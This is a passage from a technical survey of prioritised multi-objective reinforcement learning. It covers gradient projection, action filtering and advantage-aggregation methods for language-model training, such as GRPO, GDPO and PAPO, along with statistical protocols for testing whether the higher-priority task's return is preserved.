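The first term is the first-order gain, and the second is the most that curvature can reduce it. The bound rules out a loss if the step size h is at most 2(g1·d)/(L|d|²). But whenever the projection has removed a conflict with the first task, g1·d is zero, so the largest step it allows is zero. The convergence theorem requires steps within this limit whose sizes add up to infinity. It therefore doesn't cover training in which the tasks keep conflicting, which is when the priority matters.

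A second bound in the paper is on the change in J1 between the old policy and the new one:

h(g1·d)/(1 − γ) − (2γC/(1 − γ)²)·√(D/2).

Here C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average first-task advantage of the new policy's actions, and D limits the divergence between the two policies. With g1·d = 0, γ = 0.99, C = 0.01 and D = 0.0002, the bound is about −2. The true loss may be far smaller than this worst case, but a lower bound of −2 doesn't protect the first task.

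Projection also protects the first task's current return, which may be far below the best possible return, and it gives no protection when the policy is at that best return. In the earlier example, with J1 = 10 − x² and J2 = x, the first task is at its optimum at x = 0, so g1 is zero and every direction satisfies g1·d ≥ 0. The second task can then move the policy to x = h, which lowers J1 by 0.01 if h = 0.1 and by 1 if h = 1. At x = h the gradients point in opposite directions, so projection leaves nothing of g2, and LPPG reduces N to 1 and moves back towards x = 0. The possible loss therefore depends on the step size, which was not chosen as a limit on that loss.

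Estimation can cause a similar gap. In the navigation tests, the robot incurs the avoidance penalty only inside the obstacle. If the latest runs contain no collisions, the estimated gradient for avoidance may be close to zero, so projection removes almost nothing from the goal's gradient. Qiu and colleagues similarly attribute the failures without random selection to early runs, which cover so few states that a direction that harms a higher-ranked task can look harmless.

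A designer can loosen the rule to g1·d ≥ −s, with a small positive s. This allows a loss of up to hs per update, again to a first approximation. Unlike with ε and δ, the total loss allowed depends on the number of updates. With h = 0.001 and s = 1, it could reach 10 after ten thousand updates. Qiu and colleagues set s to zero in all their experiments.

### Compared with filtering actions

Prioritised soft Q-decomposition can reuse an avoidance policy and old recordings when the goal changes. The methods in this section train one network for one ranking, so changing the goal or the ranking generally requires training the whole network further. PPO also learns from fresh runs of the current policy, so it can't use most old recordings. Qiu and colleagues describe a version of LPPG that learns from stored experience, but they don't test it.

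The robot also behaves differently during training. After 10,000 steps, the robot trained with LPPG was driving through the obstacle and off the map, and it began to find ways around the obstacle between 30,000 and 80,000 steps. With an accurate Q1, a filter prevents such collisions while the robot learns the second task. Learning Q1 by trial and error also involves collisions, so this advantage is greatest if the robot has already learned avoidance, for example in a simulator.

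Policy gradients are easier to use with continuous actions, because the algorithm doesn't have to search for the best first-task action in every state. With LPPG, the designer also doesn't have to choose ε, but someone willing to give up a tenth of J1 has no direct way to specify that. Lagrangian training takes δ as an input and applies it to the whole return.

A filter with exact values limits the first-task loss, J1* − J1, to at most ε/(1 − γ), though this bound may be loose. None of these training methods has a comparable bound for a network of ordinary size.

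## Ranking two rewards in language-model training

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning often have to rank two rewards too. The first task may be to answer a question correctly, and the second to keep the answer short or make few tool calls (requests to outside programs such as a calculator or a search engine). Correctness has priority because a short wrong answer is of little use. The methods in this section apply the ranking to the advantages, which determine whether training makes an output more or less likely.

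Much of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets the advantage

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

When each answer has a single advantage, training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. PPO instead estimates a separate advantage for each token (a word or part of a word), using a second network, the critic, that it trains to predict returns. It can therefore reinforce one part of an answer and discourage another.

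### How a length bonus can reinforce a wrong answer

One way to train on two rewards is to calculate an advantage for each and add them, A1 + αA2, where α is the weight on the second task. Suppose the first reward is for correctness and the second for brevity, and a wrong but unusually short answer has A1 = −1 and αA2 = +1.5. The sum is +0.5, so training makes the wrong answer more likely. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) calls this "advantage priority inversion".

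An ordinary group of answers can produce one. Suppose the model writes eight answers, each reward is 0 or 1, and α = 1.

| Answers | Number | A1 (correct) | A2 (short) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 4 | 1 | −0.58 | 0.42 |
| Wrong, short | 2 | −1 | 1.73 | 0.73 |
| Wrong, long | 2 | −1 | −0.58 | −1.58 |

Training reinforces the short wrong answers more strongly than the correct ones. Plain GRPO instead adds the rewards first and then calculates a single advantage, which is 0.58 for both kinds of answer.

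*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) recommends computing a separate advantage for each reward, because adding the rewards first loses information. In a group of two answers where one earns nothing, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. But separate advantages also give a rare bonus more weight, which is why the short wrong answers rank highest in the table.

With 0-or-1 rewards, a small enough α rules out reversals, although Yuan and colleagues say that a smaller α only makes them less frequent. In a group of G answers with at least one correct, A1 for a wrong answer is at most −1/√(G − 1), and A2 for a short one is at most √(G − 1), so any α below 1/(G − 1) prevents reversals. This limit is 0.14 for eight answers and 0.07 for sixteen. However, such a small α also weakens the second task where the two rewards agree. If the first reward is graded, A1 can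 be arbitrarily close to zero, so no fixed α is sure to prevent reversals.

### Paying the bonus only for correct answers

Gating gives the second reward only if the answer meets a threshold on the first. In the group above, no correct answer is short, so no answer gets the length bonus and all four wrong answers get −1.

Liu and colleagues compared gating the length reward with lowering its weight, using a 7-billion-parameter model that had to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They attribute the weak effect of the smaller reductions to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward. With their own method, GDPO, gating raised AIME accuracy from 53.1 to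 57.7 per cent and the share of over-long answers from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Accuracy before training was 55.4 per cent. Gating also made the effects of changing the weight more predictable.

Gating discards any difference between wrong answers. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing about length from that question. Yuan and colleagues think this wastes useful information. They seem right about tool use, where a model could learn to avoid a pointless call even on a question it gets wrong. This is less clear for length, since a wrong answer may be short because the model gave up early.

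A more serious problem is that gating doesn't limit the loss in J1. Suppose a model answers correctly 90 per cent of the time if it reasons at length and 60 per cent of the time if it reasons briefly. A correct answer earns 1, and a correct short answer earns another 1. Brief reasoning then earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average and long reasoning earns 0.9, so training favours brief reasoning and accuracy falls to 60 per cent, even though only correct answers earn the bonus. Under a total allowance of δ = 0.1, the model could reason briefly at most a third of the time.

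Gating can also make training discourage correct answers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, give an example with three correct and three wrong answers, where a length penalty applies only to the correct ones and lowers their rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The longest correct answer's reward is then below the group average of 0.255, so its advantage falls from about 1 to −0.17. Their method compares the lengths of correct answers only with one another, so a long correct answer gets a weaker positive signal but never a negative one. On easy school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way shortened its answers by 77 per cent and lost 1.1 per cent in performance. The next-best method shortened answers by 68 per cent and lost 4.3 per cent.

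If every answer in the group is correct, the second reward alone determines the advantages. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight correct answers, one of which has a length score 0.01 below the others. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives that answer a score of −2.47. In a group with four correct short answers and four wrong ones, each wrong answer gets only −1.87. Training can therefore discourage a slightly long correct answer more strongly than a wrong one.

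For a single question, this respects the ranking, because the second task should decide only between equally correct answers. But one network answers all questions, and pressure to be brief on easy ones may shorten its reasoning on hard ones. Leng and colleagues found evidence of this. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, instruction-following and writing, using GDPO with gated secondary rewards. When they repeated the training without those rewards, the mathematics score was 7.9 points higher and the writing score 5.3 points lower. The mathematics score from the second run is a rough estimate of J1*, so the gated length reward lowered performance on the first task by an estimated 7.9 points. Halving that reward's weight recovered much less of the loss than removing the reward did.

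Leng and colleagues' own method adjusts the secondary scores as little as possible while ensuring that an answer with a higher main reward never gets a lower secondary score, and that all answers with the maximum main reward get the same one. It raised the mathematics score from 41.3 to 48.8, nearly as high as without secondary rewards. However, training no longer favours the shorter of two correct mathematics answers. They also point out that the method constrains how a group's answers are scored, not the model's expected main reward after an update.

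*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite, using its secondary reward, a judge model's rating of the reasoning, only to rank correct answers against each other. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 51.3 per cent on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 46.3 when trained on correctness alone and 46.7 when the two rewards were multiplied, which is a form of gating. But in Leng and colleagues' tests, where the secondary reward in mathematics was for length, the method had the lowest mathematics score of the seven existing methods on all three models. Ranking correct answers by a second reward therefore seems to help when that reward favours better reasoning and to do harm when it favours less reasoning.

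### Preserving the sign of the first advantage

Yuan and colleagues' method, Primary Advantage Policy Optimization, is also called PAPO but is unrelated to Tan and colleagues'. If A1 and A2 have the same sign, it adds them as usual, A1 + αA2. If they have opposite signs, it uses

A = A1 × [1 − tanh(α|A2| / |A1|)],

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. A small conflict therefore has about the same effect as addition, while a large one shrinks A1 almost to zero but can't reverse it. For the wrong answer with A1 = −1 and αA2 = +1.5, tanh(1.5) is 0.905 and the result is −0.095, where addition gave +0.5.

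In PPO, the same formula applies to each token. The critic predicts the two returns with separate outputs, so the formula has an A1 and an A2 for every token.

The paper's proposition has two parts. First, the combined advantage has the same sign as A1 whenever A1 isn't zero, because the factor in brackets is always positive. Second, an answer with a positive A1 still ranks above one in the same group with a negative A1 after the final normalisation, which subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation.

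However, the final normalisation can change an advantage's sign. In the group of eight, PAPO gives 0.48 to the long correct answers, −0.06 to the short wrong ones and −1.58 to the long wrong ones. The average is −0.17, so normalisation turns these into 0.77, 0.13 and −1.67. The correct answers now rank first, but training still reinforces the short wrong ones. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that signs can change, and attribute this to a shift in the common reference point, not to the second reward overruling the first. Without the length reward, though, the short wrong answers in this group would have had an advantage of −1.

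If all the answers are correct or all are wrong, A1 is zero, so the formula reduces to αA2. In a group of wrong answers, PAPO therefore reinforces the short ones, which gating would not do.

Preserving the sign also doesn't bound the loss in J1, because the proposition only compares answers the model has already written, and J1 depends on how often it will write correct ones. Suppose the earlier model, which is correct 90 per cent of the time with long reasoning and 60 per cent with brief reasoning, currently uses each half the time. In a large group with α = 1, PAPO gives short correct answers an advantage of 1.58, long correct ones 0.04, short wrong ones −0.83 and long wrong ones −2.73. Every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, as the proposition requires. But the average advantage is 0.61 for brief reasoning and −0.24 for long reasoning, so training shifts the model towards brief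 reasoning and accuracy falls from 75 per cent towards 60.

### PAPO in practice

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 17,000 competition mathematics problems, with a secondary reward for staying within 8,000 tokens. In a separate experiment, the model answered questions using tools, and the secondary reward was for making few tool calls. The mathematics figures below are averages over six benchmarks.

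| Training | Mathematics accuracy (%) | Within length limit (%) | Tool-use accuracy (%) | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 56.7 | 84.2 | 1.40 |
| PPO, added rewards | 43.6 | 76.9 | 86.3 | 0.37 |
| PPO with PAPO | 56.6 | 80.3 | 88.9 | 0.56 |
| GRPO, added rewards | 51.0 | 81.2 | 87.7 | 0.33 |
| GDPO | 50.9 | 77.6 | 86.9 | 0.25 |
| GRPO with PAPO | 59.9 | 87.6 | 89.9 | 0.33 |

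Training on the sum of the two rewards lowered mathematics accuracy from its starting level, by 9.8 points with PPO, while PAPO raised it. Most of the PPO drop comes from two AIME tests, which have 30 problems each but count as much in the average as the benchmark with 500. In a comparison that apparently weights the problems more equally, accuracy was 57.6 per cent before training, 54.5 with PPO and 61.1 with PAPO. Using the two-output critic but still adding the advantages gave 55.7, so most of PAPO's gain over PPO came from its formula for combining the advantages.

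PAPO's lead on both mathematics rewards in the table depends on the model always picking the most likely next token. When Yuan and colleagues sampled tokens at random instead, GRPO with PAPO was still more accurate, at 60.0 per cent against 52.5 for added rewards, but it met the length limit less often, in 89.9 per cent of answers against 96.9. This trade-off suits a method that puts correctness first.

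Two of the comparisons are less informative than they look. In the tool-use test with PPO, the secondary reward had a weight of 0.3 under PAPO and 1 under addition, so the lower weight may explain some of the gain. With GRPO, both weights were 1. Yuan and colleagues present GDPO as a gating method, but they describe their version as keeping the two rewards separate, with a length reward that doesn't depend on correctness, so it may not test gating at all.

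Neither experiment includes a model trained on correctness alone. An accuracy of 59.9 per cent is higher than before training, but if training on correctness alone would have reached 65 per cent, PAPO has given up about five points of the first task's return.

A third experiment put safety before helpfulness in two 7-billion-parameter models that take images as well as text. Yuan and colleagues took an existing Lagrangian training method and used PAPO in place of its way of combining the two rewards. They report that safety improved on both models and helpfulness remained strong. On one model, they describe safety as the best of all the methods compared and helpfulness as the best or close to it. As in the other experiments, nobody set a limit on how much safety could be lost, so the result doesn't show that PAPO can keep a loss within a chosen limit.

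### A "lexicographic" reward that can prefer the worse answer

*EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to write research proposals. A judge model checks each proposal against nine yes-or-no criteria. Five are main criteria, such as feasibility and a method that can test the claim, and four are secondary, such as writing quality and length. The paper calls its reward lexicographic and defines it as

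- the number of main criteria met, if that number is at least four;
- the number of all nine criteria met, otherwise.

A proposal that meets all five main criteria earns a reward of 5, while one that meets three main criteria and all four secondary ones earns 7. If the model revises the second proposal to meet a fourth main criterion, its reward falls to 4. The stated purpose of the formula is to give the model more to learn from early in training and to make it concentrate on the main criteria once it meets nearly all of them, but the formula as printed penalises the model for reaching that point. Counting each main criterion as 5 points and each secondary one as 1 would avoid this, because all four secondary criteria together would be worth less than one main criterion. The first proposal would then earn at least 25 and the second would earn 19.

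The trained model nevertheless did better than the original on all five main criteria, probably because few proposals reached the threshold. In the final tests, the trained model's first drafts met about 1.5 main criteria on average and its revised drafts about 3.2. The judge used in training was a different model, but if it scored similarly, the reward was usually a plain count of how many of the nine criteria were met. The results are therefore evidence that training on a checklist works, but they provide little evidence about ranking its items.

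### Are weights enough?

Many developers still express a priority through weights alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) gives a weight of 1.5 to preserving a text's meaning and 1.0 to writing in a single language. The paper describes the language reward as a hard constraint, but with these weights an answer that mixes languages still gets a higher total reward than a single-language answer if its similarity score is more than 0.67 higher.

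Weighting the rewards can be enough if they hardly conflict. *SAW* (2026) describes a method that changes the reward weights during training. In one tool-use test, a small model learned the required format faster with this method than with fixed weights, but all the variants ended at about the same level on both rewards because both had nearly reached their maximum.

The best case for using weights when rewards actually conflict comes from Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on correctness, reasoning quality and conciseness, in that order of priority. Equal weights cut its accuracy on competition mathematics from 0.711 to 0.559 and its average answer from 16,300 tokens to 6,200. A weight of 25 on correctness and 1 on each of the others kept accuracy at 0.700 and still shortened the average answer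 to 13,300 tokens. But a model specialised in correctness and reasoning quality reached 0.744, so even these weights fell 0.044 short of the best accuracy shown in the paper.

Their own method starts from separately trained specialists. A student model writes an answer, and the method finds the highest-ranked objective on which the answer falls short. It then trains the student to imitate the specialist for that objective, after removing the parts of the correction that oppose higher-ranked specialists. If the answer meets every objective, the method leaves the student unchanged. With two specialists, the student reached an accuracy of 0.745.

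It also achieved 46.9 per cent of the conciseness specialist's improvement in conciseness. The correctness specialist alone achieved 39.2 per cent, so the combination added little on the second task. The 25:1 weights achieved 90.5 per cent. The weights are therefore the better choice here for a total allowance of 0.05, and the specialists are the better choice for an allowance of 0.01.

Removing the opposing parts mattered more in a longer ranking with four specialists. The student kept 90.6 per cent of the accuracy improvement with this step and 54.0 per cent without it, although each figure has a standard error of 13 to 15 points. Jang and colleagues call the method a local heuristic because it compares corrections token by token and guarantees nothing about the return on a whole answer.

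## Testing whether the first task's return was preserved

Most of these methods give no useful bound on the first-task loss, J1* − J1, so experiments have to measure it. A combined score doesn't show this loss. If J1 falls by 5 and J2 rises by 50, the sum rises by 45.

A combined score for both tasks can mislead even if it only counts failures. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, propose an acceptance test for companies that buy a policy without access to its workings. The test counts a run as a failure if the agent misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget, so a policy can't look safe by giving up early. For one simulated car, slight sensor noise raised this failure rate from 19.5 to 74.5 per cent. Safety failures fell from 19.5 to 14.6 per cent, while failures to reach the goal rose from 0 to 70.1 per cent. If safety is the first task, only the separate figures show that the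 noise did not worsen performance on it.

J2 matters too, because a policy that ignores the second task passes any test of J1.

### The reference policy

J1* is not known exactly, so testers use the return of a policy trained on the first task alone as the reference. The weaker this reference policy is, the easier it is to show "no loss". Suppose a robot trained only to avoid collisions crashes in 8 per cent of runs because its training stopped early, and longer training would have cut this to 1 per cent. A combined policy that also crashes in 8 per cent of runs matches the reference, even though it crashes eight times as often as necessary.

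The combined policy often starts from the first task's policy and trains further. This extra training may improve its avoidance, hiding any loss caused by adding the second task. Tests that compare a language model with its own earlier version, as Yuan and colleagues do, have the same problem.

A fair reference policy gets as much training as the combined policy in total, and this training is repeated with several random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a training run). Testers can keep the best of the resulting policies, but should then measure its return again in new evaluation runs, because its high score was probably partly due to luck. If the first task gives only penalties, no policy can have a return above zero, so zero serves as an absolute standard.

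Both returns also need tracking during training. A robot that learns in a real warehouse does damage with every collision, even if its final policy is good. Users see only the finished version of a language model, but the training curves can still show when the return on the first task begins to fall. When Yuan and colleagues trained with PPO on added rewards, the length reward rose quickly while accuracy became unstable or fell. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends counting a safety threshold as reached only once the policy has met it in several consecutive evaluations, because a single good result may be luck.

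### How PSQD did

Rietz and colleagues recorded both returns while their robot learned the second task. They used the map with the arch, ranked avoidance above reaching the top, and compared PSQD with five alternatives:

- soft actor-critic with a penalty for departing from the avoidance policy;
- PPO with the same kind of penalty;
- the sum of two soft Q-functions, both learned under the combined policy;
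- the sum of two soft Q-functions, each learned as if its task had sole control;
- PSQD with a penalty of −100 for each forbidden action in place of the filter.

The soft actor-critic and PPO versions and both versions of PSQD first learned avoidance alone, and all learned it almost perfectly. Only PSQD with the filter then kept collisions at zero while it learned to reach the top. It earned less on the second task than some of the others because they took a shortcut through the obstacle, which violates the constraint.

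The version with the −100 penalty is the most informative comparison, because it differs from PSQD only in how it treats forbidden actions. Each step outside the goal strip gives −5, so one forbidden action reduces the return as much as 20 extra steps, and going round the arch should have given a higher return. The problem was therefore probably in learning. An agent has to try forbidden actions before its Q2 reflects the penalty, whereas PSQD's filter excludes them from the first step. A different penalty might have worked better.

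Rietz and colleagues built or adapted all five alternatives themselves, saying that no earlier method handled ranked tasks with continuous actions. But Qiu and colleagues later ran the lexicographic PPO of Skalse and colleagues on a similar map with continuous movement, so it could have served as a closer comparison. Lagrangian training with a limit on J1 could have too. The results show that some simple ways of adding a priority fail on this map, but they don't show how PSQD compares with methods designed to enforce constraints.

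The second test used a simulated Franka Emika Panda arm, whose actions set nine joint positions. The first task gave a reward of −10 whenever any joint was inside a forbidden block of space. The second task gave a reward that rose as the hand approached a target, plus 100 for reaching it. The zero-shot policy already kept the arm out of the block, and adaptation improved the policy considerably. An arm that acted on the sum of the two Q-functions went through the block.

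This is good evidence that the filter can work with more than two action dimensions. It is weaker evidence that PSQD beats other methods there, because PSQD was compared only with summed Q-functions, and Rietz and colleagues point out that the inventors of that method never claimed it enforces priorities. The paper also plots mean returns, which can't show how often the arm entered the block. A mean of −1 could come from one step inside the block in one run out of ten, or from ten steps inside it in one run out of a hundred.

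The third test varied the per-step allowance, ε. The robot learned avoidance first, then learned from scratch to reach the top under eight values of ε, with five random seeds for each.

| ε | Avoidance | Reaching the top |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.25 | near-optimal | no progress |
| 0.63, 1.58 | near-optimal | considerable progress |
| 3.98, 10, 100 | drove through the obstacle | optimal |

The two failures are surprising given the rewards. Far from the arch, every direction is almost equally good for avoidance, so a filter with exact values and ε = 0.25 would allow nearly all of them. At the edge of the arch, driving in gives a penalty of at least 10, so a filter with ε = 3.98 should still forbid it. Presumably the learned Q1 is uneven in the open and changes too gradually at the edge, and the entropy in its soft values may add to both effects. A designer therefore can't work out a suitable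 ε from the rewards alone. The sweep also used a single map, so a value of ε chosen from such results needs fresh tests.

### How many runs are enough

Qiu and colleagues illustrate their method with 50 simulated runs of a robot going round an obstacle. If a robot completes 50 independent runs without a collision, its true collision rate could still be about 6 per cent. If the true rate is p, the chance of no collision in 50 runs is (1 − p)^50, which equals 5 per cent when p = 0.058. Fifty collision-free runs therefore rule out only rates above 5.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

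Ruling out a collision rate above 1 per cent takes 299 runs without a collision, and ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. In a test of 50 runs, a single collision raises the upper limit on the rate from 5.8 to 9.1 per cent.

GS and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson bound, which extends this calculation to any number of failures. They accept a policy if, at 90 per cent confidence, its failure rate is at most 5 per cent. If no run fails, 45 runs are enough to accept it. They ran each policy 10,000 times, and one car failed in 4.60 per cent of the runs. The upper limit on its failure rate was 5.10 per cent after a correction for testing nine noise settings at once, so they rejected it.

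Showing that the average return has hardly fallen requires a different test. It is best to run the reference and the combined policy in pairs, from the same starting state and with the same random events, and to subtract one return from the other. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the tester wants to show that the average loss is below 5. The number of pairs is

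((1.645 + 0.842) × 20 / 5)² ≈ 99.

The 1.645 gives a policy that really loses 5 points at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the 0.842 gives a policy with no loss an 80 per cent chance. With 99 pairs, a policy passes only if its measured loss is below about 1.7 points. If the true loss is 2 points, which is within the allowance, the tester needs 275 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of passing the policy.

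Pairing saves runs if the starts that give one policy a high return tend to give the other a high return too. If each policy's returns also have a standard deviation of 20, the same test without pairing takes 198 runs of each policy.

Researchers often report "no significant difference" instead. This is much weaker evidence that the return was preserved, because the smaller an experiment is, the more likely it is to miss a real loss. With ten pairs, an ordinary test for a drop would detect a true loss of 5 points only about one time in five.

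Exams for language models raise the same issue. In Yuan and colleagues' PPO experiment, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 56.7 per cent before training to 53.3 per cent after training with PAPO, or from 17 correct answers to 16 out of 30. A difference of one question can't show whether PAPO harmed accuracy or preserved it. If two equally accurate models disagreed on a fifth of all questions, with only one of them right, an exam would need about 495 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that any loss was below 5 percentage points.

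These calculations concern one trained policy. A claim about a training method needs many separate training runs, because the same method can produce very different policies. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, trained a simulated running robot three times with a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic. The average return was 3,255, with a standard deviation of 2,757 between the three policies. If a method succeeds in five training runs out of five, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Testing each policy thousands of times wouldn't lower that limit.

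A valid confidence bound can also be too loose to be useful. GS and colleagues report a policy with an average reward of 26.45 over 10,000 runs and a lower limit of −273.54. They used Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the range of possible returns but not on how much the returns actually vary. Their figures imply a range of about 20,000. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, instead used an empirical-Bernstein bound, which accounts for the observed variation. Their policies kept the average cost within budget on twelve of fifteen simulated tasks, and the bound confirmed this for every seed on ten.

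### Rare disasters behind a good average

In the earlier example of the three routes, a robot that drives through the wall in one run out of ten has an average J1 of 9, the same as a robot that brushes the wall every time. Averaging J1 over only the worst tenth of runs distinguishes them, giving 0 for the first robot and 9 for the second. For a quantity to be minimised, this measure is called conditional value at risk.

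Tetteh and Fleming ran their tests in Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated safety tasks. Each run lasts up to 1,000 steps, and its total cost, mostly a count of violations, should stay within a budget of 25. They tested policies from five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, with 100 runs each. In the worst tenth of runs, the average cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

Most of those policies also exceeded the budget on average, so reporting the average would have been enough to identify them. Tetteh and Fleming's own method on a pushing task is a better example of a hidden problem, because its average cost was 20 but its average over the worst tenth was 204. In *BCPPO* (2026), 18 of 175 trained policies (about one in ten) met the budget on average but exceeded it in the tail.

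The tail is harder to measure than the average, because the worst tenth of 100 runs is only ten runs. Controlling the tail may also be impossible without giving up the second task. When Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints on one navigation task, the return fell towards zero while the average cost in the worst tenth of runs stayed above about 130. On simulated running and walking tasks, however, several methods kept the tail cost within its limit and still achieved high returns.

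*Deep Reinforcement Learning* also recommends reporting the share of steps with a violation and the largest single violation. Because J1 discounts late collisions, testers should count collisions without discounting as well.

One can also compare whole distributions. *SteinGate* (2026) bounds a policy's tail risk by measuring how far its distribution of costs is from that of a safe reference policy. In prioritised composition, the first task's policy is the natural reference. But if that policy has rare disasters, staying close to it doesn't rule them out.

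### Second tasks chosen to cause harm

A second task that seldom conflicts with the first is an easy test. For example, a robot whose goal lies in open space may preserve J1 without any priority mechanism. The obvious hard case is r2 = −r1. Rietz and colleagues discuss such a pair and explain why adaptation should handle it, but they don't test it.

This is a demanding test for a filter, because training on the second task teaches the robot to seek out states where Q1 overrates a harmful action, including states that an ordinary goal would never lead to. The loss in first-task return has a theoretical limit of ε/(1 − γ). If that limit is 10 and the robot loses 14, the filter must be passing actions whose true shortfall is above ε. A loss below 10 is less conclusive, because training may have missed the most harmful behaviour.

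For methods that alter the training update, the same test can be far too easy to pass. With r2 = −r1, the second task's gradient is opposite to the first's, so gradient projection removes all of it. PAPO's formula for GRPO multiplies every first-task advantage by the same factor, 1 − tanh(α), which the final normalisation then cancels. Training proceeds as if the second reward didn't exist, so that reward can't lower J1. But PAPO's formula can still let a length reward lower accuracy, as in the earlier example of long and brief reasoning.

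Testers should therefore also include a second task in which the easiest way to earn r2 lowers J1, such as reaching a goal directly behind the wall, or earning a bonus for short answers to questions that need long reasoning.

The starting states also matter. PSQD's zero-shot robot got stuck only when it started from certain positions in the middle of the map, and a test that started it elsewhere would have missed this. Errors in Q1 are most likely where the robot seldom went while learning the first task, so some test runs should start in places where the second task leads the robot. The reference policy should start from the same places, since some of them may be dangerous for any policy.

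The same applies to changes in the environment. In tests by GS and colleagues, a simulated robot failed 2.9 per cent of the time under normal conditions, 3.0 per cent with noise in its actions, and 68 per cent with noise in both its actions and its sensors. If a combined policy's failure rate rose like this, only running the same test on the first task's own policy could show whether adding the second task caused the rise.

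### Estimating the loss from old recordings

Testing a new policy on a real robot may be too dangerous, so off-policy evaluation estimates its return from recordings of an older policy. The usual method, importance weighting, gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce than the old one was. Each step has a ratio, the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's, and the run's weight is the product of these ratios. If a run has two steps, and each recorded action had probability 0.5 under the old policy and 0.8 under the new one, the run's weight is 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56.

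Over long runs, the weights become extreme. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of almost 14,000, so a single run can dominate the average. High-confidence methods therefore cap the weighted returns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the returns must first be rescaled so that none is negative, and that the cap must not depend on the recordings used for the evaluation. Capping can then only lower the average, so a lower limit on the capped average is also a lower limit on the true one.

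Suppose the rescaled return is 1 for a run without a collision and 0 for a run with one. In 1,000 recorded runs there are no collisions, and after capping at 5 the weighted returns average 0.8. By Hoeffding's inequality, the lower limit at 95 per cent confidence is

0.8 − 5 × √(ln 20 / 2,000) ≈ 0.61.

Even if no recording contains a collision, the test guarantees only that the new policy avoids collisions in at least 61 per cent of runs. With 100,000 recordings and the same capped average, that lower limit would be 78 per cent. A higher cap would cut less from the average but widen the margin of error.

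The old policy must also have had some chance of taking every action the new one takes, which maximum-entropy training helps ensure. PSQD defines the combined policy's probabilities only up to a constant, which an evaluator would also have to estimate in every recorded state.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes off-policy evaluation as a natural check before deployment. A narrow confidence interval above the old policy's return suggests that the new policy is safe to use, while a wide one means that the data are inconclusive. *Hi-CoLA* (2026) applies the idea to flexible-route public transport. It learns a high-confidence lower bound on performance from real operating data, trains the policy to maximise that bound, and then compares the bound with a baseline to decide whether to deploy the policy. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient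 Policy Learning* (2025) uses such a bound as a constraint during training, and *PERRY* (2025) constructs confidence intervals from real and synthetic data.

For prioritised composition, the baseline would be J1* − δ. If the policy is chosen and evaluated on the same recordings, the bound has to account for that choice. Keeping some recordings aside for the final check is simpler.

A policy trained only on safe data still needs to be tested. Haroon and Fleming trained policies to imitate only recordings that stayed within the safety budget, yet on three of twenty tasks the resulting policy exceeded the budget on average. PSQD's offline adaptation similarly discards every forbidden step, and the policy it produces also needs testing.

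### A short protocol

1. Before training the second task, fix δ in the units of J1. If rare failures matter, also fix a maximum failure rate, such as one collision in 100 runs.
2. Train the first task alone with several seeds, for as many steps as the combined policy will get in total. Choose the best policy as the reference and measure both of its returns on fresh runs.
3. Choose ε and any other settings on one set of starting states, then leave them alone.
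4. Train with the intended second task, with a tempting one and with r2 = −r1. Record both returns throughout.
5. Run the reference and the final policy in pairs from new starting states, including places where the second task leads. Calculate the number of pairs in advance from δ and the spread of the differences in a small trial. For a maximum collision rate of 1 per cent, plan at least 299 runs.
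6. Report the average loss in J1 and the failure rate, each with its upper 95 per cent limit, along with the average over the worst tenth of runs and the gain in J2.
7. Accept the policy only if the upper limits are within the values fixed in step 1. If a limit is too high because there were too few runs, plan a larger test with new runs.
8. To make a claim about the method, repeat the whole procedure with new training runs and count how many of the resulting policies pass.
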